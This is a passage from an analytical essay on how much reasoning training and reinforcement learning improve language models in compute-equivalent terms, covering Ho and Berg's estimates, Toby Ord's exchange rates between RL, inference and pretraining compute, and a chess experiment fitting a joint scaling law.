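Suppose that k is 1.4 and m is 25, so that a non-reasoning model with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50, and that its reasoning counterpart scores 80. Since ln(80/20) is about 1.39, a non-reasoning model would score 80 when x is 25 + 1.39/1.4, or 25.99. That is 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 9.8.

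On a sigmoid, each extra point corresponds to more compute as the score approaches the maximum. In this example, a reasoning model that scored 90 would have a gain of 37, and one that scored 95 would have a gain of about 130. The gain also depends on the assumed maximum. If faulty questions kept even a perfect model from scoring above 95, a score of 90 would imply a gain of almost 100 instead of 37.

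Ho and Berg used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level), MATH level 5 (hard problems from high-school competitions) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a harder competition). On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its "high" reasoning setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation for other versions of o1, for its successor o3, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

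The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. The increase may have been much smaller for o1. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. If both models started from GPT-4o and the 20% limit holds for o3, o1's reasoning training took less than 2% of GPT-4o's training compute.

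Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, notes that extending the Transformer curve from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to 10²³ FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Ho calls such extrapolation heroic, but even a small fraction of that advantage would be much larger than a tenfold gain from reasoning.

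### Guessed pairs and a borrowed curve

The calculation requires a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model that share the same pretraining, and outsiders have to guess which models those are. Ho and Berg considered the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because OpenAI might have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* supports this pairing, reporting that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For Claude, Ho and Berg relied on Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet, but the upgrade may have included more than reasoning training.

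GPT-4o had also been through ordinary post-training, so the figure of 9 measures what reasoning training, along with any other changes in o1, added to a finished chat model. It does not measure the total gain from post-training over the base model.

Other model families gave no usable estimate. Llama had no clear reasoning model, Google had not disclosed enough to estimate the compute used for its Gemini models, and there were too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok. Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its chat model V3 would also miss whatever V3 had already learned from reasoning training, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an early version of R1.

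Researchers who train the models themselves can avoid the guessing. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) trained two versions of each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One version learned from a larger model's answers alone, and the other from answers that included the larger model's written reasoning. Both versions had the same pretraining and the same teacher, but they learned by imitation, so the experiment does not measure reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied pretraining and added reinforcement learning in a chess experiment.

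Even with the right pair, the curve may be wrong. OpenAI's newer GPT models had better algorithms and data as well as more compute, but the sigmoid is fitted as if compute caused all of their improvement. Ho and Berg warn that this can make the curve too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too low. In the invented example, lowering k from 1.4 to 1 raises the gain from 9.8 to 24. Each fit also uses few data points, and some models may have been trained on the test questions.

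The largest gains also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there is not enough pretraining text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, a leading model in 2025. Developers could add synthetic data, but this would probably change the scaling curve.

### Which tests improved

With the largest thinking budget, 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. This may not mean that reasoning helps most with mathematics, because the GPT models had a larger gain on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models had a larger gain on MATH.

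Ho and Berg also looked at all the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from both models in a pair. On about 10% of them, reasoning models did essentially no better on average, which means a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. On most of the rest, they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. They showed little sign of improvement on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

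One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is easy for a competition problem but hard for a short story. Ho and Berg think this is broadly right but found exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, several reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

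The 10% probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help. People who build benchmarks prefer questions with definite answers because they are easy to grade, and developers can most easily reward a model on the same kind of question. Much of what people use AI systems for is harder to grade.

### How much came from thinking longer

A reasoning model outperforms its predecessor both because training has changed its weights and because it writes much more before it answers. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off without changing the weights. They took 3.7 Sonnet's gain over 3.5 Sonnet when thinking was off as the contribution of training, and divided the gain when thinking was on by that amount to get the contribution of longer thinking. The two factors were roughly equal, so a total gain of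 10 would split into about 3.2 × 3.2.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used the same data in October 2025 and reached a different result. His analysis builds on a problem Ho and Berg had mentioned, which is that 3.7 Sonnet writes more than 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. In Epoch AI's data, it writes two to three times as many tokens on average, and extended thinking multiplies that number by another 10 to 20. Newer models also write at length with thinking off. *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) argues that token limits explain many of the differences between benchmark scores with thinking on and off.

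Ord therefore compared the models at equal answer length. When he plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens, the points lay close to a straight line. 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly below this line. Ord attributed the vertical distance between its score and the line to training, and the rest of the improvement, which came from longer answers, to inference compute.

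| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the first doubling or tripling of length, which Ho and Berg's method assigns to training and Ord's assigns to longer answers. On MATH, Ord's 28 points correspond to answers about 30 times as long, or

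28 / log₁₀(30) ≈ 19 points per tenfold increase

At that rate, answers two to three times as long are worth 6 to 9 points. Adding these to Ord's 6 points for training raises training's share to 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. On GPQA Diamond, where the answers were somewhat more than ten times as long, the same adjustment raises training's share to around 60%. The average of the two benchmarks is then close to Ho and Berg's even split. This reconciles the two estimates only approximately, because it applies an average length ratio to individual tests, and because Ho and Berg divide a compute-equivalent gain while Ord divides percentage points.

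Ord's comparison better isolates the effect of training at a fixed answer length, but it has weaknesses. The data cover only four settings of 3.7 Sonnet, three with thinking and one without. All four give longer answers than 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord had to extrapolate the line to reach 3.5 Sonnet's answer length. The line must also bend eventually, because scores cannot exceed 100%. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy gains from more inference compute diminish beyond a certain point. Ord accepts that a sigmoid would be more accurate near the limits but finds that longer answers still account for most of the improvement. If 3.7 Sonnet also had better pretraining than 3.5 Sonnet, some of the few points that Ord attributes to reasoning training would be due to pretraining, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

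Neither method gives training and the longer chain of thought independent shares of the gain, because each depends on the other. Reasoning RL taught the model to use a chain of thought 30 times as long. If 3.5 Sonnet had been forced to write that much, it might have improved very little, and by that comparison almost all of the gain would come from training. Yet turning off the long chain of thought would also remove most of the gain. Ord's result shows what users must pay for with every answer. It does not mean that the model could have done nearly as well without the training. On the separate question of returns to further training, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds that RL compute must typically grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

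Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, listing long reasoning and the training behind it among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain holds only training compute fixed, so if one model also writes 30 times as much per answer, part of its advantage comes from inference compute that the calculation leaves out.

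The choice of method has a large effect on the human-prior argument. The hypothetical model in the first section had a gain of 10 from reinforcement learning, so in compute-equivalents its reinforcement learning added nine times as much as its pretraining supplied. With an even split, the training factor is only 3.2, and reinforcement learning adds 2.2 times as much as pretraining. With Ord's split for MATH, and a score that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the factor is

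10^(6/34) ≈ 1.5

Reinforcement learning then adds half as much as pretraining did. All three figures could describe the same training run and weights. Whether the human prior appears to dominate depends on how one counts the longer answers, and that count does not measure how far the training moved the model's values.

### Whether 10 still describes the models of 2026

Ho and Berg's figure describes the first generation of reasoning models, and Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, contains no later estimate of the same kind. In February 2026, Ho still gave a figure of roughly 10 for early reasoning models and wrote that there was too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. He also guessed in that article that AI software improves by about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That rate covers pretraining and post-training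 together, so it does not update the earlier figure.

The closest measurement for newer models uses perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this kind of measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. If two base models have equal perplexity, their pretraining was about equally good by this standard. If one then scores higher after post-training, the difference must come from something other than the quality of pretraining.

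Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, applied this idea to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov regressed the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, on base-model perplexity and release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

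Over the 18 months in the data, this amounts to roughly 10 points. All 19 were already reasoning models, so the improvement is in addition to what the first reasoning training contributed. It may come from better training data and longer answers as well as more reinforcement learning. Converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds to the index, which Ivanov did not estimate. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

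There are signs that it does, at least in direction. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. But OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of its own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

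Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been an early and untypical case for Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reasoning RL reached Claude then. If so, both ways of dividing the gain are based on a model that had relatively little of the training they were meant to measure. The evidence for this is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. On one index, based on coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not speed up.

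A gain of 10 is therefore probably too low for a 2026 reasoning model compared with a chat model built on the same base, at least in mathematics and programming. How much too low is unknown. Repeating Ho and Berg's calculation on the old tests would not give a reliable answer, because a difference of one or two points can double the result as models approach the maximum score. Base models have also started improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the estimate relied on a curve fitted to the older GPT models, it would include much of that improvement in the gain from reasoning training. A new estimate therefore needs scores from new base models on harder tests,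 along with the compute used to train those models.

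## Toby Ord's exchange rates for reinforcement learning

Early reasoning training produced a total compute-equivalent gain of about 10. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord asked how much more a model improves when developers increase the compute for reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold or a hundredfold, and he answered with exchange rates between RL, inference and pretraining compute. By these rates, a millionfold increase in RL compute improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one generation of GPT models to the next.

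### From OpenAI's charts to a cube root

The first exchange rate comes from two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for each answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and had no numbers at first, but OpenAI later released a version with relative values. Each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute.

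Increasing inference compute 100-fold raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The same improvement therefore takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord concludes that increasing RL compute 10,000-fold improves accuracy about as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold.

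The 10,000 figure is rounded up. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point improvement takes about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, which follows o1's training over three orders of magnitude and o3's over a fourth, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%. At that rate, the same improvement takes about 7,400 times the compute. A chart with so few points doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

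Ord also compared models at different answer lengths. If o3's tenfold increase in RL over o1 has the same effect as using about 3.2 (√10) times as much inference, o3 should match o1 with roughly a third of the tokens, and it does. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of science and software repair. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord infers that increase from the pattern itself, so GPT-5 is weaker evidence than o3.

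The second exchange rate is between inference and pretraining. Ord takes 1,000 times as much inference to be equivalent to about 100 times as much training, citing two earlier studies. One of them, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. At that rate, 100 times as much training replaces about 225 times as much search (15²), well short of Ord's 1,000.

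The other study, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, fits the 1,000 better. For AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many attempts, about 30 times as much inference could replace a tenfold increase in training. Two such steps would replace a hundredfold increase in training with about 1,000 times as much inference. For tasks with solutions that a program can check with little compute, they estimated that a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training, which is a worse rate. But they expected most techniques for trading training for inference to replace only about a tenfold increase in training, and combinations of techniques to replace a hundredfold increase or somewhat more. Ord's rate therefore applies close to the limit of what inference can replace.

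A later comparison, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is closer to Jones's figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

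Ord's two rates combine as follows:

inference equivalent = (RL multiplier)^(1/2)

pretraining equivalent = (inference multiplier)^(2/3)

pretraining equivalent = (RL multiplier)^(1/3)

Increasing RL compute a millionfold improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold or pretraining compute 100-fold. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 is equivalent to using 3.2 times as much inference compute or 10^(1/3), about 2.2, times as much pretraining compute.

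### The total gain and the next increase

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for less than 20% more training compute. This is compatible with Ord's estimate that ten times as much RL is worth only 2.2 times as much pretraining, because Ho and Berg measured everything that reasoning training added, starting from almost no RL, while Ord measured the return to one further increase.

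Ord's formula gives a similar total. OpenAI's chart covers a thousandfold increase in RL during o1's training, and the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Some of this agreement is luck, because the formula compares two nonzero amounts of RL and its result depends on the starting amount. GPT-4o solved only about a tenth of the AIME problems, so o1 had already improved considerably by the first point on either RL chart. Ho and Berg's figure also includes the benefit of longer answers.

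The table shows how the returns change for the hypothetical model from the first section, which has 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, 10²³ FLOP of RL and a gain of 10. It applies Ord's formula to three further tenfold increases in RL. The last column compares the benefit of one extra FLOP of RL with that of one extra FLOP of pretraining.

| RL compute (FLOP) | RL share of training compute | Increase in total training compute | Gain | Value of an extra FLOP of RL, relative to pretraining |
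|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1% | – | 10 | 33 |
| 10²⁴ | 9% | 1.09 times | 22 | 3.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 1.8 times | 46 | 0.33 |
| 10²⁶ | 91% | 5.5 times | 100 | 0.033 |

Every tenfold increase in RL multiplies the gain by the same 2.2, but each adds more to the cost of training than the last. The first adds only 9%. Ord uses almost the same figures for the step from o1 to o3 and calls it a bargain, since the alternative was to triple the number of reasoning tokens in every answer. The third tenfold increase multiplies the cost of training by 5.5.

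The last column follows from the exponent. A 1% increase in pretraining compute raises the model's compute-equivalent by 1%, while a 1% increase in RL compute raises it by a third of 1%. An extra FLOP is therefore more useful in RL until RL compute reaches a third of pretraining compute, after which it is more useful in pretraining. The calculation assumes that the two effects multiply and that developers have enough text to expand pretraining.

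In July 2025, xAI said it had passed that level. It announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI training. A chart in the launch video showed about equal compute for pretraining and RL. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3.

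Outsiders can't check the claim of parity precisely. The announcement gives no absolute figure for either stage and says that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

If the stages were equal, RL used about 155 GWh. A millionfold increase would take 155,000 TWh, or about five years of world electricity production, which is also Ord's figure. Ord adds that xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five new data centres the same size as the current one. On these numbers, RL alone cannot deliver another improvement as large as a new GPT generation.

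Yet Ord also estimated, in November 2025, that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By the same formula, that increase was worth a 100-fold increase in pretraining. The same exchange rate can therefore support both the view that RL has so far contributed as much as a new generation of GPT at a low price and the view that more RL in the next training run would contribute little for its cost.

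For the human-prior argument, the total is more relevant to a model that already exists, because all of its training shaped its dispositions. The return to the next increase matters for predicting later models. Between the first and third rows of the table, RL compute grows a hundredfold but the gain grows less than fivefold. This low return limits how far dispositions move if they shift in line with the skill that RL adds. But if they shift with the amount of RL, each further improvement in skill requires much more of the training that might displace humanlike values. The exchange rate gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

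### How steep the RL curve is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a February 2026 response to Ord, objects that the slopes come from a few points on one company's charts. Ord had acknowledged that OpenAI published RL curves only for AIME and that other companies treat such data as confidential. He argued that the other companies can't be getting notably better returns from RL, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This argument is weak because equally good models may have used very different amounts of RL.

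Epoch AI also cites a study of RL scaling in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the scaling slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so the result may not hold at that scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and Epoch AI thinks better methods and training tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

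Jones's experiment gives another reason to doubt that RL always scales poorly. AlphaZero learns by reinforcement, so the training compute in that experiment was RL compute. In Hex, a tenfold increase in RL compute replaced a 15-fold increase in search, whereas for o1 it replaced only about a threefold increase in inference. But a small network learning a board game from scratch differs greatly from a language model, so the experiment is an uncertain guide both to how RL scales in language models and to what pretraining on text is worth.

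Ord linked the shallow slope to how little information RL conveys per FLOP. In an online discussion of his argument, one commenter questioned this explanation, pointing out that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve to the right without making it flatter. To flatten the curve, RL must become less efficient as training goes on.

Longer answers could have that effect. When DeepSeek trained R1, the model's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If each step costs as much as its answers are long, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute pays for only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

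log(steps) = ½ × log(compute)

and the slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Ord agreed that this could explain much of the effect. It accounts for a square root rather than a cube root, and the rest of Ord's exponent comes from the exchange rate between inference and pretraining.

If longer answers are the cause, developers may be able to improve the slope by controlling answer length. The commenter also expected overfitting to become less of a problem as companies spent more on training data. They guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, rather than Ord's 3 times.

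These disagreements seem modest until they enter an exponent:

| Assumption | Pretraining equivalent of 10 times as much RL | RL increase needed to match 100 times as much pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's two rates | 2.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Ord's RL rate, with Jones's rate for training and inference | 2.7 | 51,000 |
| The commenter's guess | 3.2 to 4.6 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| RL slope twice as steep, otherwise Ord's rates | 4.6 | 1,000 |
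| RL slope twice as steep, with Jones's rate | 7.1 | 225 |

The estimate for a single tenfold increase varies by a factor of about three, so 2 to 7 is a reasonable range for the gain from o1 to o3. The figure of a million is much less certain and could be several thousand times too high. At the low end, the increase in RL would be 225-fold, which would be expensive but not absurd.

### Tasks that longer thinking cannot reach

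An exchange rate between RL and inference assumes that either one can produce the same improvement. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. If 10,000 times as much RL were equivalent to 100 times as much inference, xAI could have matched Grok 4's performance by letting the pre-RL model think 100 times as long. Epoch AI likewise notes that RL enables models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference.

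Ord replied that his argument already allows for this, since RL is what makes longer chains of thought useful. His main claim is that users must then pay for the longer answers, so RL does not replace rising inference costs. Epoch AI largely agrees, because harder tasks often need more steps. But on this reading the exchange rate is less general, because it holds only over the range where both curves are still rising. Ord notes that accuracy on some tests levels off below 80% as inference increases. Beyond that range, no amount of inference matches the effect of RL, much as no amount of pretraining matches a scaffold for a task that a bare model cannot attempt.

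### Falling prices and distilled reasoning

Epoch AI's other main objection is that the cost of inference falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The actual decline may be slower, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

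Ord accepts that costs fall but expects cost to limit how fast developers can increase inference. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and a thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to about $1,000 a day. He thinks $10 a day is near the limit for most people, although some businesses might pay far more. The commenter who had raised the question about Grok 4 replied that models that can do longer tasks would be worth more to their users. This dispute is about economics and does not affect the exchange rate.

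Distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers, affects the exchange rate more directly. A company can run a strong model with a lot of inference compute, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train another model on them. The second model may then reach the same answers with less inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, therefore separates inference used to serve customers from inference used to produce training data, which, like training, needs to be done only once.

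This makes it hard to tell which stage produced a gain. If a new model trains on reasoning that an earlier model learned through RL, it gets some of the benefit of that RL without any RL of its own. When such text enters pretraining, a smaller share of the pretraining data is human writing, so the human-prior argument is somewhat weaker even if the new model's RL compute stays small.

### Evidence from 2026

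In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year". RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and about tenfold again after that. By the cube-root formula, the full hundredfold increase would be equivalent to 4.6 times as much pretraining. This outlook was milder than in the original post from October 2025, where Ord allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from RL that takes little compute. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two".

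Later results do not test the formula well. METR's finding that OpenAI's base models improved much faster from early 2026 makes an overall slowdown less likely, but it concerns pretraining. Ivanov found in a regression that scores kept rising at equal perplexity, but the regression does not isolate the effect of RL compute. The larger slope that Epoch AI cites comes from small experiments. Ord's half-as-steep slope therefore remains a fair description of o1 and o3 in mathematics, but applying it to the models of late 2026 is a guess.

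## A chess experiment that varied pretraining and reinforcement learning

Ord's formula gives the same exchange rate for every model because it assumes that a given increase in RL always has the same effect. Testing this assumption means training many models with different amounts of both pretraining and RL, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues tested it with small models that play chess. They found that RL improves models faster if they have had more pretraining, so the exchange rate differs from model to model.

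### Human games, then puzzles

The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next move in human games from 2022 on the website Lichess. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check. The games came from players of all levels, so they contain many mistakes, as ordinary text does.

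Fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before they moved. A pretrained model sampled possible continuations of a position, and software grouped the ones that began with the same moves. Each training example listed these continuations and ended with the one a chess program rated best. The models' written reasoning therefore consists entirely of chess moves.

In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles that each have one correct sequence of moves. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise. The researchers used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and stopped pretraining at different points, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps and tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models rarely solved puzzles at the hardest level, so the researchers excluded it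 from the overall scores.

### The joint law

Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt (pass@1), measured on the third and fourth levels of difficulty.
- N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens.
- L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. It is the logarithm of perplexity.
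- C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP.
- f(L) is the score of a model with loss L after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL.
- g(N, T) is the slope, or how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score.

The fitted formula for the first term is

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

This gives a score of 14% at a loss of 0.55, 24% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.45, so each equal reduction in loss raises the score by more than the last. The differences between the pretrained models persisted through RL. The rank correlation between low loss and a high score was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰.

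The slope depends mainly on the amount of pretraining data. The researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

When a single run was predicted from all the others, the typical error was about 2 points. It rose to 4.8 points when all the 680-million-parameter models were predicted from smaller ones, which is a reason for caution in applying the law to much larger models. The slope was also harder to predict than the score at the reference point.

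The straight line approximates part of an S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had proposed for RL in 2025:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^γ)

Here R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the model would reach with unlimited RL, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible improvement, and γ sets how steep the curve is. The slope at any point is

γ × ln 10 × (R − R₀) / (A − R₀) × (A − R)

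The slope is greatest halfway up and close to zero at the start and near the ceiling. The straight part can be long. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving log-linearly over many thousands of steps.

Only the smallest chess models trained long enough to show their ceilings. Among ten models with 20 million parameters, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. If these estimates are right, some of the poorly pretrained models could not match the best one with any amount of RL.

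### An exchange rate that depends on the model

The joint law can be turned into an exchange rate. Suppose that a model with loss L and slope g gets more pretraining tokens, which lowers its loss to L′ and raises its slope to g′. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude by which the original model's RL must grow to match it. The two scores are equal when

f(L′) + g′ × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref) = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL + x − log₁₀ C_ref)

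and solving for x gives

x = [f(L′) − f(L) + (g′ − g) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)] / g

If the model with more pretraining gets exactly 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the term containing (g′ − g) is zero. The rate is then the improvement from the extra tokens divided by the slope of the RL curve.

To quantify this, we also need to know how loss falls with the number of tokens, T. Shen and colleagues fitted the usual formula, in which loss is the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the model gets larger and a term that shrinks with more data. The data term is proportional to 1/T^0.679, so it falls by a factor of 4.8 with every tenfold increase in tokens.

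The table combines the fitted f and this exponent with invented values for the rest. The loss is 0.47 plus a data-dependent term that starts at 0.08. The slope starts at 3 points and rises by 1.7 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Model size is fixed, so pretraining compute changes with the number of tokens.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Points per tenfold increase in RL | RL increase that matches twice the tokens | Token increase that matches ten times the RL |
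|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.550 | 14.2% | 3.0 | 55 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 T | 0.487 | 28.1% | 4.7 | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 100 T | 0.474 | 32.7% | 6.4 | 1.2 times | none is enough |

Under Ord's cube root, every row would have 8 in the fifth column and 2.2 in the sixth. The sixth column is the compute-equivalent gain from ten times as much RL for a model of fixed size. This gain is undefined in the last row because ten times as much RL raises the score by 6.4 points, while even unlimited data would raise it by only 1.4.

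Most of the change from row to row comes from diminishing returns to data. Doubling the tokens adds 5.2 points in the first row and 0.5 in the last, while the slope of the RL curve only doubles. A developer with more compute would normally enlarge the model too, so the rate would change less than in this example. It would also change more slowly for language models, because the data-dependent part of their loss falls by a factor of only about 1.9 with every tenfold increase in tokens.

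The rate also depends on how much RL the models get. With 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL instead of 10²⁰, the values in the fifth column would be 25, 1.7 and slightly less than 1. A value below 1 means that extra pretraining makes the model worse. This is implausible, and the value probably results from extending the straight lines too far from the reference point.

The same pattern affects how developers should divide their compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When the researchers also used the joint law to choose the best model size, the best share rose from about 20% to 28%. Ord's constant rate would imply 25% at every budget. These percentages are imprecise because dividing the compute somewhat differently barely changes the score, but the upward trend persists when the researchers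 allow for this.

RL achieved little when the starting model had too little pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary language models that learned chess through RL. A separate chess network graded every move, giving the models much more feedback than a simple reward for the right answer, but they still stopped improving far below expert level. The paper traces this to the models' poor understanding of chess after pretraining, which RL alone may not be able to fix.

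### One attempt or sixteen

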